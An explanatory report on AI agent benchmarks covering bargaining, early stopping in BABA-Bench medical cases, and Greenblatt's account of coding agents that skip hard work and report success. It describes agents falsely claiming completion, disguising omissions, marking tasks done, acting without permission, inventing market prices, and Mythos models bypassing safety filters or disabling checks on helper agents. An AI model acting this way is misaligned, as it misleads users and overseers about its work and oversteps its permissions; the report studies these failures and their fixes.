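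Part of the gap may come from judgment about prices rather than from conceding to buyers. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after rival buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The asking prices, set before any buyer pushed back, account for $20 of the $30 difference.

Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and the effect almost disappeared when Anthropic controlled for this. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more than others. The published p-value for that estimate implies a margin of error of roughly $4 in either direction, so the result is also consistent with a saving of $3 on a typical purchase. Participants chose their own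 instructions, so the hard bargainers may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. An instruction to be tough may be harder to turn into results, because an agent has to know which price to open with and when to refuse. It's also possible that the agents were already bargaining about as well as they could.

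### Conceding to the other side

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) measures concessions more directly. The buyer and the seller each have a secret limit, and the buying agent's score is its share of the gap between the two limits. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a deal at $60 scores 1, a deal at $80 scores 0.5 and a deal at $100 scores 0. The seller, always played by Gemini 3 Flash, opens above the buyer's limit, and the two have up to ten rounds to agree.

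The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models scored at or near zero, meaning the sellers captured almost all of the available gains. Telling the agents to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's average score by 0.12 and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

A second score compares each of the agent's steps with those of a simple, competent negotiator. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95 percent of the price negotiations. Microsoft calls this negligence. The other three models negotiated diligently in about 90 percent of theirs and still got poor deals, which Microsoft attributes to a lack of ability. The buyers may also have been at a disadvantage because the seller always named a price first. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that higher opening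 prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers did better when they made the first offer.

These low scores depend at least partly on the setup. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the same price negotiation in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, and in their version GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.985. The difference from the first benchmark may lie in the prompts, the tools or the opponent. It suggests that GPT-4.1 could have done better there, unless the adapted version was easier.

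Hua and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to bargain, first on examples of good negotiation and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final deal. In one case, an item was listed at $275 and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The untrained model opened at $209, which left it no room to compromise, and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and settled at $190. In the negotiation adapted from Microsoft's benchmark, the untrained model's average opening offer was 95.6 percent of the most its user would pay, and 62 percent of its opening messages revealed that limit or mentioned a budget. After training, the average opening offer fell to 36.1 percent of the limit, the disclosures almost disappeared, and the score rose from 0.174 to 0.838.

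Hua and colleagues attribute the untrained model's concessions to training that makes assistants open, agreeable and eager for consensus. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, likewise suggest that training for agreeableness could cause early concessions even in a model that reasons well. Anthropic gave the same explanation for Claudius's discounts, and the evidence here is also indirect. Reinforcement learning alone failed to improve the small model on the secondhand listings, because the model almost never tried a low opening offer and so did not learn that one could work. It needed examples first, which suggests that it lacked technique as well as firmness.

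### What the user would want

Users sometimes care more about goodwill than about a low price. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that the market would be with coworkers, so it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." His agent's goal included a friendly price, so conceding a few dollars was not accommodation. Microsoft similarly notes that pushing too hard over a meeting time can damage a relationship that matters more than the time slot.

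Firm bargaining can also lose deals. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes a study in which language-model agents made cautious proposals that others usually accepted. People conceded less and had more proposals refused, and the groups ended up with similar total gains. Hard bargaining may lead to dishonesty as well. Hua and colleagues' trained model made up some of the market prices it quoted to sellers.

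Whether taking the first offer serves the user also depends on whether the savings from later offers are worth the wait. In the example of the three restaurants, suppose each ten-minute wait costs a hungry customer $4 in inconvenience. Including the wait, the first meal then costs $22, the second $23 and the third $24, so the agent that took the first offer served the customer best. If the offers were for a kitchen repair at $2,200, $1,900 and $1,600, the same 20 minutes would save $600, and most users would want the agent to wait.

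Users may not notice when an agent bargains poorly for them. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Opus represented 28 people in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku represented the same people in the other. Of these, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

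## BABA-Bench: agents that finish with required work open

An agent that stops early when arranging medical care can leave the patient with nothing, whereas a shopping agent that stops early usually still buys something its user can use. A prescription for a walker, for example, doesn't help until someone delivers the walker. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models on this kind of medical work. In 1,053 of 1,974 runs, the agents failed to secure everything the case required, and most of those runs ended because the agent itself closed the case.

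### Forty-seven patients' cases

Patient advocates in the United States help people obtain care that a clinician has already recommended. They find out which insurer will pay, follow up on prescriptions and order equipment. Vasudevan and colleagues turned 47 anonymized real cases into simulations that they call worlds. Expert advocates decided what each case required and what the agent must not do. A typical world has six required outcomes and seven parties, such as clinics, insurers and suppliers. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and has to find everything else by asking.

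In one world, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent must confirm what she needs, find out how her insurance covers a replacement, get a new prescription and a letter from the repair company, and arrange delivery. It must then check that she has received the walker and schedule a follow-up. The agent needs separate permission from her to contact her prescriber, her insurer and other organizations. None of the 42 runs of this case achieved every required outcome.

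Almost everything the agent does, from asking a question to waiting for a reply, uses one of 150 actions, and the prompt shows how many remain. After every action, the software updates a case file of what the agent has learned and done, so forgetting explains less here than it did in Andon's shops. The agent closes the case with a "finish" tool, which takes a final summary. Before using a world, the researchers ran a program to confirm that a safe route to all the outcomes existed within the limit. The median route has 16 operations.

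A program also grades the runs by checking the state of the world and each action the agent took. A run is complete if it reaches all the required outcomes. It gets a "strict pass" only if the agent also had the necessary permissions, had confirmed the facts it relied on, and did nothing prohibited. Agents completed 921 runs and got a strict pass in 667. In the other 254 they broke a rule, most often by acting without permission. In one of these, Claude Opus 5 obtained a patient's consent to contact his primary care office, then cited that consent when booking an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic. The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort, since runs with violations averaged 80 steps and strict passes averaged 56.

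### How the incomplete runs ended

Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71 percent) ended when the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Another 219 used all 150 actions. The remaining 90 ended before reaching the action limit, and a separate cap of 300 model replies may account for some of them. Only 3 percent of the early finishes contained no operation, so the agents nearly always did some of the work first.

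The models differed greatly in how long they kept going. Each had 141 runs, three for every world.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps | Runs that used all 150 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 115 | 70.7 | 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 93 | 90.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76 | 69.1 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 74 | 96.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41 | 67.1 | 0 |
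| Inkling | 11 | 126.7 | 76 |

Models that worked longer did not always complete more cases. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, kept going longest but completed the fewest cases, while Opus 5 completed the most and took fewer steps than Grok 4.6 or Muse Spark. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case of early stopping. It left 87 runs incomplete and ended all of them before reaching the action limit.

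Two reviewers labeled what each agent's closing summary claimed, without knowing the model or the grade, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the counts are approximate. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32 percent) came from incomplete runs. Programmers also complain about this kind of false report from coding agents. Claims of completion were correct 88 percent of the time for Opus 5 and 30 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5.

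These premature completion claims account for only about 22 percent of the incomplete runs. About a third of all summaries reported both finished and open work. An agent that lists open work and closes the case anyway can't have believed all the work was done, though it may have thought the rest was somebody else's job.

### Finding the route

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the agents failed mainly because they did not work out which steps to take. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 a verified list of steps for each case, including the necessary waits, Gemini's share of complete runs rose from 38 to 97 percent and Muse Spark's from 52 to 98 percent. The share of strict passes rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for Gemini and from 44 to 97.2 percent for Muse Spark.

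But a list of steps also shows the agent what remains undone. An agent that would otherwise have quit after three phone calls, with plenty of leads left, would do better with a list too. The experiment therefore can't separate agents that couldn't find the next step from those that didn't look for it. Giving the agents the required outcomes without the steps would help distinguish them.

With less reasoning, Gemini completed 26 percent of its runs and Muse Spark 44 percent, so thinking about the case mattered. When the researchers removed delays, deadlines and misleading contacts, Muse Spark's completion rate rose by only 2 percentage points and Gemini's fell by 8. Frustration with slow or unhelpful offices therefore probably does not explain most of the early finishes.

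Earlier evidence also points to a lack of ability. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks got longer, bad planning and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. A language model assigned the causes, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40 runs (kappa 0.84).

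### Early endings on other benchmarks

Early stopping is common outside health care. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size, such as planning deliveries. Each agent could make as many tool calls as a reference solution had needed, plus a margin. In 2.4 percent of failed final answers on the smallest tasks and 54 percent on the largest, the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and still had more than half of its calls left.

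Agents with hours to work often stop early too. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two benchmarks of engineering tasks on which an agent can keep improving its score until a deadline. On AutoLab, agents ended 66 percent of 665 runs themselves, typically after about a third of the time. On FrontierSWE, 77 percent of 1,517 runs ended before the 20-hour limit. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even when it hadn't improved their score. On AutoLab, 87 percent of the agents that stopped claimed to have completed the task, and only 3 percent mentioned the time.

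In an extreme example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the model qwen3.7-max had a whole research project to carry out. It wrote a hypothesis, said it was "Ready for your next instruction", and stopped after about 65 seconds without running an experiment. Stopping to wait for instructions would be normal in a chat, where a user replies to each message.

Running out of time is the more prominent problem on some benchmarks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that 17 models, working through a computer's command line, often timed out after partial progress. When they stopped voluntarily, they had frequently failed to check their work properly. How often agents time out rather than stop voluntarily therefore depends on the tasks and the limits as well as the models.

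Failing agents often have the information they need to notice their mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), an agent had received the evidence but none acted on it. One agent assigned to verify answers noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Claude labeled the runs, and nobody has yet checked its labels of the evidence against a person's. If those labels are roughly right, the agents could have avoided many failures by paying attention to what they had already found, without searching further.

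In the same study, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the lead agent in 26 of one system's 58 runs. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who saw only the final answers would wrongly count these runs as cases where the agents chose to stop early.

### When stopping is right

An agent can also waste money on a task that it will never finish, so stopping early is sometimes the right decision. Suppose the work so far is worth B to the agent's owner. Going on costs c and has a probability p of finishing the task, which would add a value of V. The expected result of going on is

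p × (B + V) + (1 − p) × B − c = B + p × V − c.

Stopping gives B, so the agent should go on only while

p × V > c.

The rule no longer includes B. The work an agent has already done matters only as evidence of its chance of success and of what finishing would still require.

In BABA-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash cost about $1.20 per case, or 2.6 cents a step, and left an average of 104 of its 150 actions unused. Using them all would have cost about $2.70 more. If finishing a case is worth $50 (an invented figure), continuing is worth the cost if the chance of success is above 5.4 percent. If finishing is worth only $5, the chance must be above 54 percent.

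The chance that another attempt succeeds usually falls as the agent uses up its best ideas. Suppose each attempt costs $2, finishing is worth $50, and the next three attempts have chances of 20, 10 and 3 percent. Their expected gains before costs are $10, $5 and $1.50. The third gain is less than the $2 cost, so even a maximizer that counts costs would make two more attempts and then give up.

An agent can go wrong by applying the rule to one step at a time. A phone call that only produces another phone number has no chance of finishing the case by itself. But if the next call has a 30 percent chance of finishing it and each call costs $2, the two together cost $4 and are worth $15 on average. BABA-Bench has many such chains, because agents often have to ask one party how to reach the next.

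Zheng and colleagues derive a similar rule for tasks with a running score. The expected gain from the next step is the chance of an improvement times its likely size. A long spell without progress lowers the chance, but the likely size depends on how far the run's score is below what other runs reach. In one AutoLab task, a rule that stops any stalled agent would have treated two runs of the same model alike, because each had gone without progress for about a tenth of the allotted time. The run with 65 points later gained another 22.7, and the run with 91 gained 1.

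### Teaching systems to give up

Several groups have tried to automatically stop runs that are likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small models as they played a crafting game or shopped on a simulated website. The classifiers often predicted failure from the first few rounds. With settings meant to preserve 90 percent of successful runs, stopping the runs predicted to fail cut the text the models generated by 25 to 60 percent.

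Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to watch coding agents from outside. Every three steps, the monitor reads the agent's latest actions and estimates whether the run will fail. Liang and colleagues show that this lowers the cost per solved task only if

g > m + r,

where g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one set of tasks, it avoided 16 percent of the running costs. But the monitoring cost 45 percent and the mistakes another 4, so each solved task became about a third more expensive.

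The small monitor did better, but it still had trouble recognizing runs that would fail. On the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it kept 99 percent of the successes and reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5 percent, but it caught only 5 percent of the failures. On a more expensive set, it reduced the cost per solved task by 24 percent but stopped 28 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. That tradeoff is bad for an owner who values a working program at far more than the few cents or dollars it takes to produce.

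*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, in long research tasks, signs of a model's uncertainty predicted failure only near the end. An agent that quits such a task early because it is uncertain would often abandon a run that could still succeed.

### Was it worth going on?

Under the stopping rule, an early finish is weak pursuit only if continuing required little sacrifice and was likely enough to help. BABA-Bench clearly meets the first condition because the grade gives no credit for unused actions, the agent could see how many it had left, and the rest of a run would have cost a few dollars.

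It is harder to tell whether continuing would have helped. A completed safe action never blocks another safe route, so most cases were probably still solvable when the agent closed them, but the agent would still have had to find the route. The published counts imply that 251 runs used all 150 actions and that only 32 of them (13 percent) were complete. That rate would be enough to justify continuing if a finished case were worth $50. However, 76 of the 251 runs came from Inkling, the weakest model, and none came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the rate is a poor guide to what Gemini would have achieved.

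Repeated runs offer a better test because they show whether the same model could complete the same case. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 288 (27 percent) involved a case that the model completed on another attempt. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was 18 of 87. The agents in these runs could have succeeded, at least with some luck in where they looked first. In the other 73 percent of incomplete runs, the model failed the case all three times, which suggests that it either lacked the ability or consistently stopped too soon.

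Nobody made the BABA-Bench agents continue after they called "finish", so direct evidence of what further work would have achieved has to come from elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues compared runs that stopped with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept working. The runs that kept working gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Zheng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which software prevented agents from stopping after they declared a task complete. Scores rose by 7 to 25 percent, but this result covers only three selected runs.

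Blocking an agent's unsupported claim of completion doesn't always get the work done. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a checker that rejects such a claim unless the agent's records support it. In 66 runs that began with unfinished work, agents under an ordinary controller stopped without support 40 times, while agents under the checker never did. But across all 132 runs, including those that began with the work done, supported completions rose only from 92 to 97. Each agent had at most three more tool calls, which left it little room to recover.

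The agents in BABA-Bench also never saw the list of required outcomes, so some may have reasonably thought they had done enough. That explanation is weaker for tasks with explicit briefs. In one case that the benchmark rates as light, an agent had to find food pantries for a homebound man in Texas and text him the details. The brief explicitly said that the task was incomplete until the agent had sent the information. Only 5 of 42 runs achieved every required outcome. The published totals don't show whether the other 37 skipped the text message or missed something less obvious, such as a pantry's registration rules.

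## Coding and research agents that stop early and report success

BABA-Bench could count unfinished cases because a program checked every required outcome. Most research and much programming has no such check, so users often have to rely on the agent's own report. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes how misleading these reports can be. "Misaligned" here means that the AIs don't really try to do what they are supposed to do. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, and both tended to leave parts of large tasks undone and report success.

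The essay is one expert's account of his own unusual use of agents, with few figures. Greenblatt often gives agents very hard tasks that are difficult to check and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see these problems less often. His examples are therefore better evidence of what the behavior looks like than of how common it is.

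### A paper to reproduce

For a small research project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and test some further ideas. (The reversal curse is the finding that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.) The model ran in Claude Code with the standard prompts, and Greenblatt told it that it was working autonomously and should complete the task thoroughly. It often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than he had asked, and its output didn't mention this.

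Greenblatt doesn't list what was missing from this project, but he saw that across tasks the models tended to skip the harder parts, where they were more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. Their reports contained long lists of what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks. If a report mentioned an omission at all, it might do so in a limitations section, worded so that a reader wouldn't realize the agent had simply skipped something.

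Greenblatt describes one programming task in detail. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch to other work while it waits for something, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model planned the conversion and tests, then wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible, and it didn't test the new code. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice, saying that the old versions "remain for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt told it to remove them, it did only part of the job and again didn't say so.

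Other users report similar behavior. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a reader says that Opus 4.6 adds a new function next to the old one, moves some of the code over, and declares the job complete. Another example comes from AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on shared goals. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, agents there "completed" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as done.

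### Asking the agent directly

When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers and said the job was done, although the script had printed errors. When Greenblatt later found that the computers didn't work and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed.

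These admissions suggest that the agents had the information they needed to write an accurate report, but it is less clear that they knew their reports were wrong when they wrote them. Another reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. A model may not compare its work with the instructions until a direct question makes it do so. In that case, the first report would be careless rather than knowingly false, though the agent would still have skipped an easy check.

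An agent might also admit that its work is incomplete to accommodate the user, since a question about whether the work is complete may sound like a complaint. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in something that had none, and it repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at. In his main examples the work was incomplete, so the admissions were true. But testing how reliable such admissions are in general would also require questioning agents that had finished their work.

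The reasons the agents give for stopping are less trustworthy. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 sometimes called it future work or a documented limitation, or claimed to be short of time when it had no time limit. When questioned, it said it had been looking for an excuse to exit. Greenblatt doubts that the model has enough insight into itself for this explanation to be much more informative than another AI's reading of the same record.

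The explanations agents give for stopping early can be unreliable. In *All automations are stopping early as of today*, a bug report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user writes that agents running on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had worked for a couple of weeks and then all began to stop after about a minute. Such a sudden change suggests a fault in the software around the model, but when the user asked agents why they had stopped, they sometimes made up nonsensical reasons.

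### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt tentatively calls this behavior apparent-success-seeking: the AI acts so as to seem to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He thinks Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did this because they had acquired a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training, along with a tendency to rationalize them, and not because they were carrying out a plan to deceive him.

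His main suspect is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. An invented example shows how this could teach a model to skip work. Suppose a grader gives one point for each part of a task that works, and takes one away for each part that is broken or that it notices is missing. If the model has a probability p of getting a part right, attempting it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

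If the model skips the part without saying so, and the grader notices with probability q, the average is −q. Skipping therefore scores better when

q < 1 − 2p.

Skipping a hard part with a 30 percent chance of success scores better on average than attempting it if the grader notices fewer than 40 percent of omissions. Skipping an easy part with a 90 percent chance of success always scores worse on average. Admitting an omission always loses a point because it reveals the omission to the grader. Training with this grader would therefore favor a model that does the easy parts, skips the hard ones and doesn't mention skipping them, much like the behavior Greenblatt saw.

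The evidence for this cause is indirect. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who runs a software security company says much of its work with AI is setting up each task so that the model believes people can check every aspect of the result. If models work harder when they expect a thorough check, that fits Greenblatt's explanation. Another reader had heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of these behaviors. Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the essay, and the reader found it better at finishing the whole job. The report about the rules is secondhand, and a new model differs from the old one in many ways, but the improvement is what one would expect if training were the cause.

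An employee of an AI company replied that models misreport their work out of simple learned habits, without strategy or persistence, and that this makes the problem easier to detect and less frightening than deliberate scheming. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thinks stronger versions of the behavior could eventually lead to an AI takeover. The employee already knew about the behavior but concluded from the essay that it was more common than they had thought.

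### Running out of context

Another explanation is that the agents stopped early to avoid running out of context. Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens, and Greenblatt often saw it finish just before the window was full. In training, some scaffolds may have handled long histories badly or cut off any run that exceeded the limit, so that unfinished work received no reward. A model trained this way would learn to finish before the limit, and would keep doing so in a scaffold with compaction, where the habit is no longer useful.

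Opus 4.6's early stopping is harder to explain this way, because it tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in a window of a million. That left at least 300,000 tokens, more than the entire window of Opus 4.5. The amount of text could still have contributed, because the model may have misjudged its limit or found it harder to keep track of the task. Greenblatt also notes that his scaffold generally kept Opus 4.6 away from the limit, so it might have behaved worse closer to it. Running the same tasks with windows of different sizes would help separate these possibilities.

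Anthropic's engineers came to a somewhat different view of Opus 4.5. They reported in one engineering post that the "context anxiety" of Sonnet 4.5 was gone in this model, and more cautiously in another that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the behavior. They and Greenblatt may have been looking at different kinds of work, since Anthropic's agents were building applications from written specifications, while many of Greenblatt's tasks were loosely specified.

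Both explanations involve habits learned in training, and both may be right. But a shortage of context explains only why an agent stops early, not why its report is misleading, because an agent that has to stop early can still include one sentence on what it left out.

### Some models keep going

Developers comparing models available at about the same time have found large differences in persistence. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes projects at the company behind Cursor in which hundreds of agents worked together, in some cases for weeks. Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier, take shortcuts and hand control back quickly, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much better at staying focused and finishing what it started. Lin gives no figures for this comparison. Greenblatt had likewise heard that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, oversold its work less, though it was also less competent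 at loosely specified tasks.

The way Cursor organized the agents mattered too. At first, all of them had equal status and chose their own tasks. They avoided difficult problems, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress. Lin's team then had some agents plan and others carry out assigned tasks. Each worker kept going until its task was done, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether to continue. With this arrangement, the agents spent almost a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. The agents had therefore avoided difficult problems partly because none of them was responsible for solving them.

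### Lists, tests, reviewers and restarts

Developers have converged on a few repairs for early stopping, the first of which is a written list of requirements. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a setup in which one agent turns a short request into a list of features before others start building. AI Engineer (2026), an account of a conference talk, gives examples such as building a browser or a copy of the messaging app Slack. ericfode's summary of the Anthropic post mentions a list with more than 200 items. A later agent with no memory of the earlier work can consult the list instead of assuming that a half-built program is finished.

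Each item then needs a test, preferably one that uses the program as a customer would. Greenblatt found his agents very reluctant to do this. They preferred narrow tests they were confident of passing, perhaps because training had penalized failed tests. Anthropic's engineers had the building agent and a separate testing agent agree in advance on what would count as done at each stage of a project. The two agents agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor in a video game maker.

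A separate reviewer is useful because agents tend to praise their own work. Anthropic's engineers found it much easier to make a reviewer skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. In one test, Opus 4.6 spent about four hours and $124 building a music production program. The reviewer called it a strong app but noticed that users couldn't move sound clips along the timeline. In a second round, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't record anything.

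Greenblatt's reviewing agents, however, sometimes believed the workers' flattering reports of their own work, and they were more likely to detect cheating if he told them what kind to look for. He once asked an agent to combine several attempts at a task and describe how they differed. It didn't clearly say that one attempt had scored high by cheating, though it said so immediately when he asked.

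The last repair is to restart the agent until the work passes. In one version, which programmers call the "Ralph Wiggum" method, a short script checks whether the agent has finished and restarts it if it hasn't. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working system in an evening with a script and a file listing the tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Code now has a command, /goal, for giving the agent success criteria to check its results against.

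A restart loop needs a reliable test for when to stop. Greenblatt began with written instructions to work thoroughly and not to stop early, which Opus 4.5 often ignored. He then added a checklist for the agent to complete before it exited, and required it to have a second agent review the work. Finally, he added a program that let the agent stop only after it wrote a particular sentence stating that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

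To close loopholes, Greenblatt made the agent return to the top of the checklist after fixing a problem, and insisted that it fix problems rather than just document them. He also removed any hint of hurry, because the agent used it as an excuse, and found that the agent used a budget the same way. A planning agent outside the loop helped further by dividing the work into smaller tasks, checking the results and assigning whatever was missing to a new task.

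The final system mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it was slow and produced bloated results. Opus 4.6 often skipped parts of the task without a very thorough checklist, but using one did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks. In the areas where the models behaved worst, Greenblatt estimates that targeted fixes resolved about 80 percent of one problem and 50 percent of a related one.

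### What the repairs say about ability

Restarting an agent can help distinguish work it could have done but didn't from work it couldn't do. Suppose an agent can meet 190 of a project's 200 requirements. In each run, it completes 70 percent of the achievable requirements that are still open, then stops.

| Runs completed | Achievable but still open | Beyond its ability | Total open |
|---|---|---|---|
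| 0 | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who saw only the first run might conclude that a third of the project was too hard for the agent, when the true figure is 5 percent. With real restarts, not all of the agent's gains come from persistence. It also gets an empty context window and another chance to be lucky, and it learns from the checks what is missing.

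Still, Greenblatt's repairs largely worked without a change of model, so Opus 4.5 and 4.6 must have been capable of much of the work they had skipped. In an even clearer example from the LessWrong discussion, a user says that Opus 4.6 often identifies the right solution to a design problem, rejects it as too large a change, and applies a superficial fix instead. When the user makes it undo the fix, it carries out the proper solution, usually in less time than the superficial one took. The model therefore already had the ability and information it needed. But the same user has never seen it finish reorganizing code used in more than about 100 places, even with the million-token context window, and that may well be a limit of its ability.

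Sometimes encouragement alone makes a difference. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Willison quotes prompts in which a researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researcher repeatedly told the model not to switch to another target or settle for an easy result. According to Willison, such encouragement was the main human contribution to 60 hours of work, which cost an estimated $100,000.

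On its own, the model would probably have abandoned a problem it could solve. That wouldn't necessarily have been weak pursuit of the goal, because most attempts to break a serious cryptographic scheme fail and this one was expensive. The model could reasonably have judged that the chance of success didn't justify the cost. The user's design problem involved no such tradeoff.

### Greenblatt's forecast and newer Claude models

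In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that these behaviors would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. He was more confident about early stopping than about overselling. The forecast covers tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

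Anthropic's own tests suggest a large improvement. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) analyzed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the abilities and safety of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to that analysis, Fable 5 summarized its programming work dishonestly in 4.6 percent of cases in one test, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 is smaller than the models Greenblatt used, so the comparison doesn't show how much Fable 5 improved on those. Greenblatt had also warned that a fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, while misbehavior is most common near the limit of what they can do.

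The same system card describes failures in Anthropic's everyday work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, counts 886 real sessions and six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts and got around safety restrictions. The commentary attributes these failures to lapses in judgment, honesty and diligence rather than a lack of ability. The examples show that similar behavior persisted in this much stronger model, but not how often it occurred.

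Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a later version, reports that the model was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks disabled. It did this to complete the user's task, so these cases show a lack of restraint rather than a lack of effort.

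Cursor's view of Claude has also changed considerably since Lin complained that Opus 4.5 took shortcuts. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's team says it was suspicious of Fable 5's high scores on the team's hardest problems. The team read the model's reasoning to check for cheating and found that it was solving problems no other model had solved. Anthropic published the story to promote its product.

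### GPT-6 Astra and the security review

The software developer Armin Ronacher calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "relentless in its pursuit of completion", but says he doesn't yet know how to use it for actual software engineering.

Willison reports a complaint from Jacob Sansbury's company, which makes Spawn, an online game that players can change by typing requests. AI agents do most of the development. The company asked Astra to make the fixes recommended by a security review, and everything stopped working. Astra had gone through the whole product and secured the vulnerable features by turning them off, marking each one to be turned on again after the fixes.

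Turning off a vulnerable feature can be a sensible emergency measure, and Astra left a record of what it had done. If it planned to make the repairs next, its mistake was to disable the entire game first. If it considered the job finished, it had followed the request literally but defeated its purpose. It is unclear from Sansbury's account, as Willison quotes it, which of these happened.

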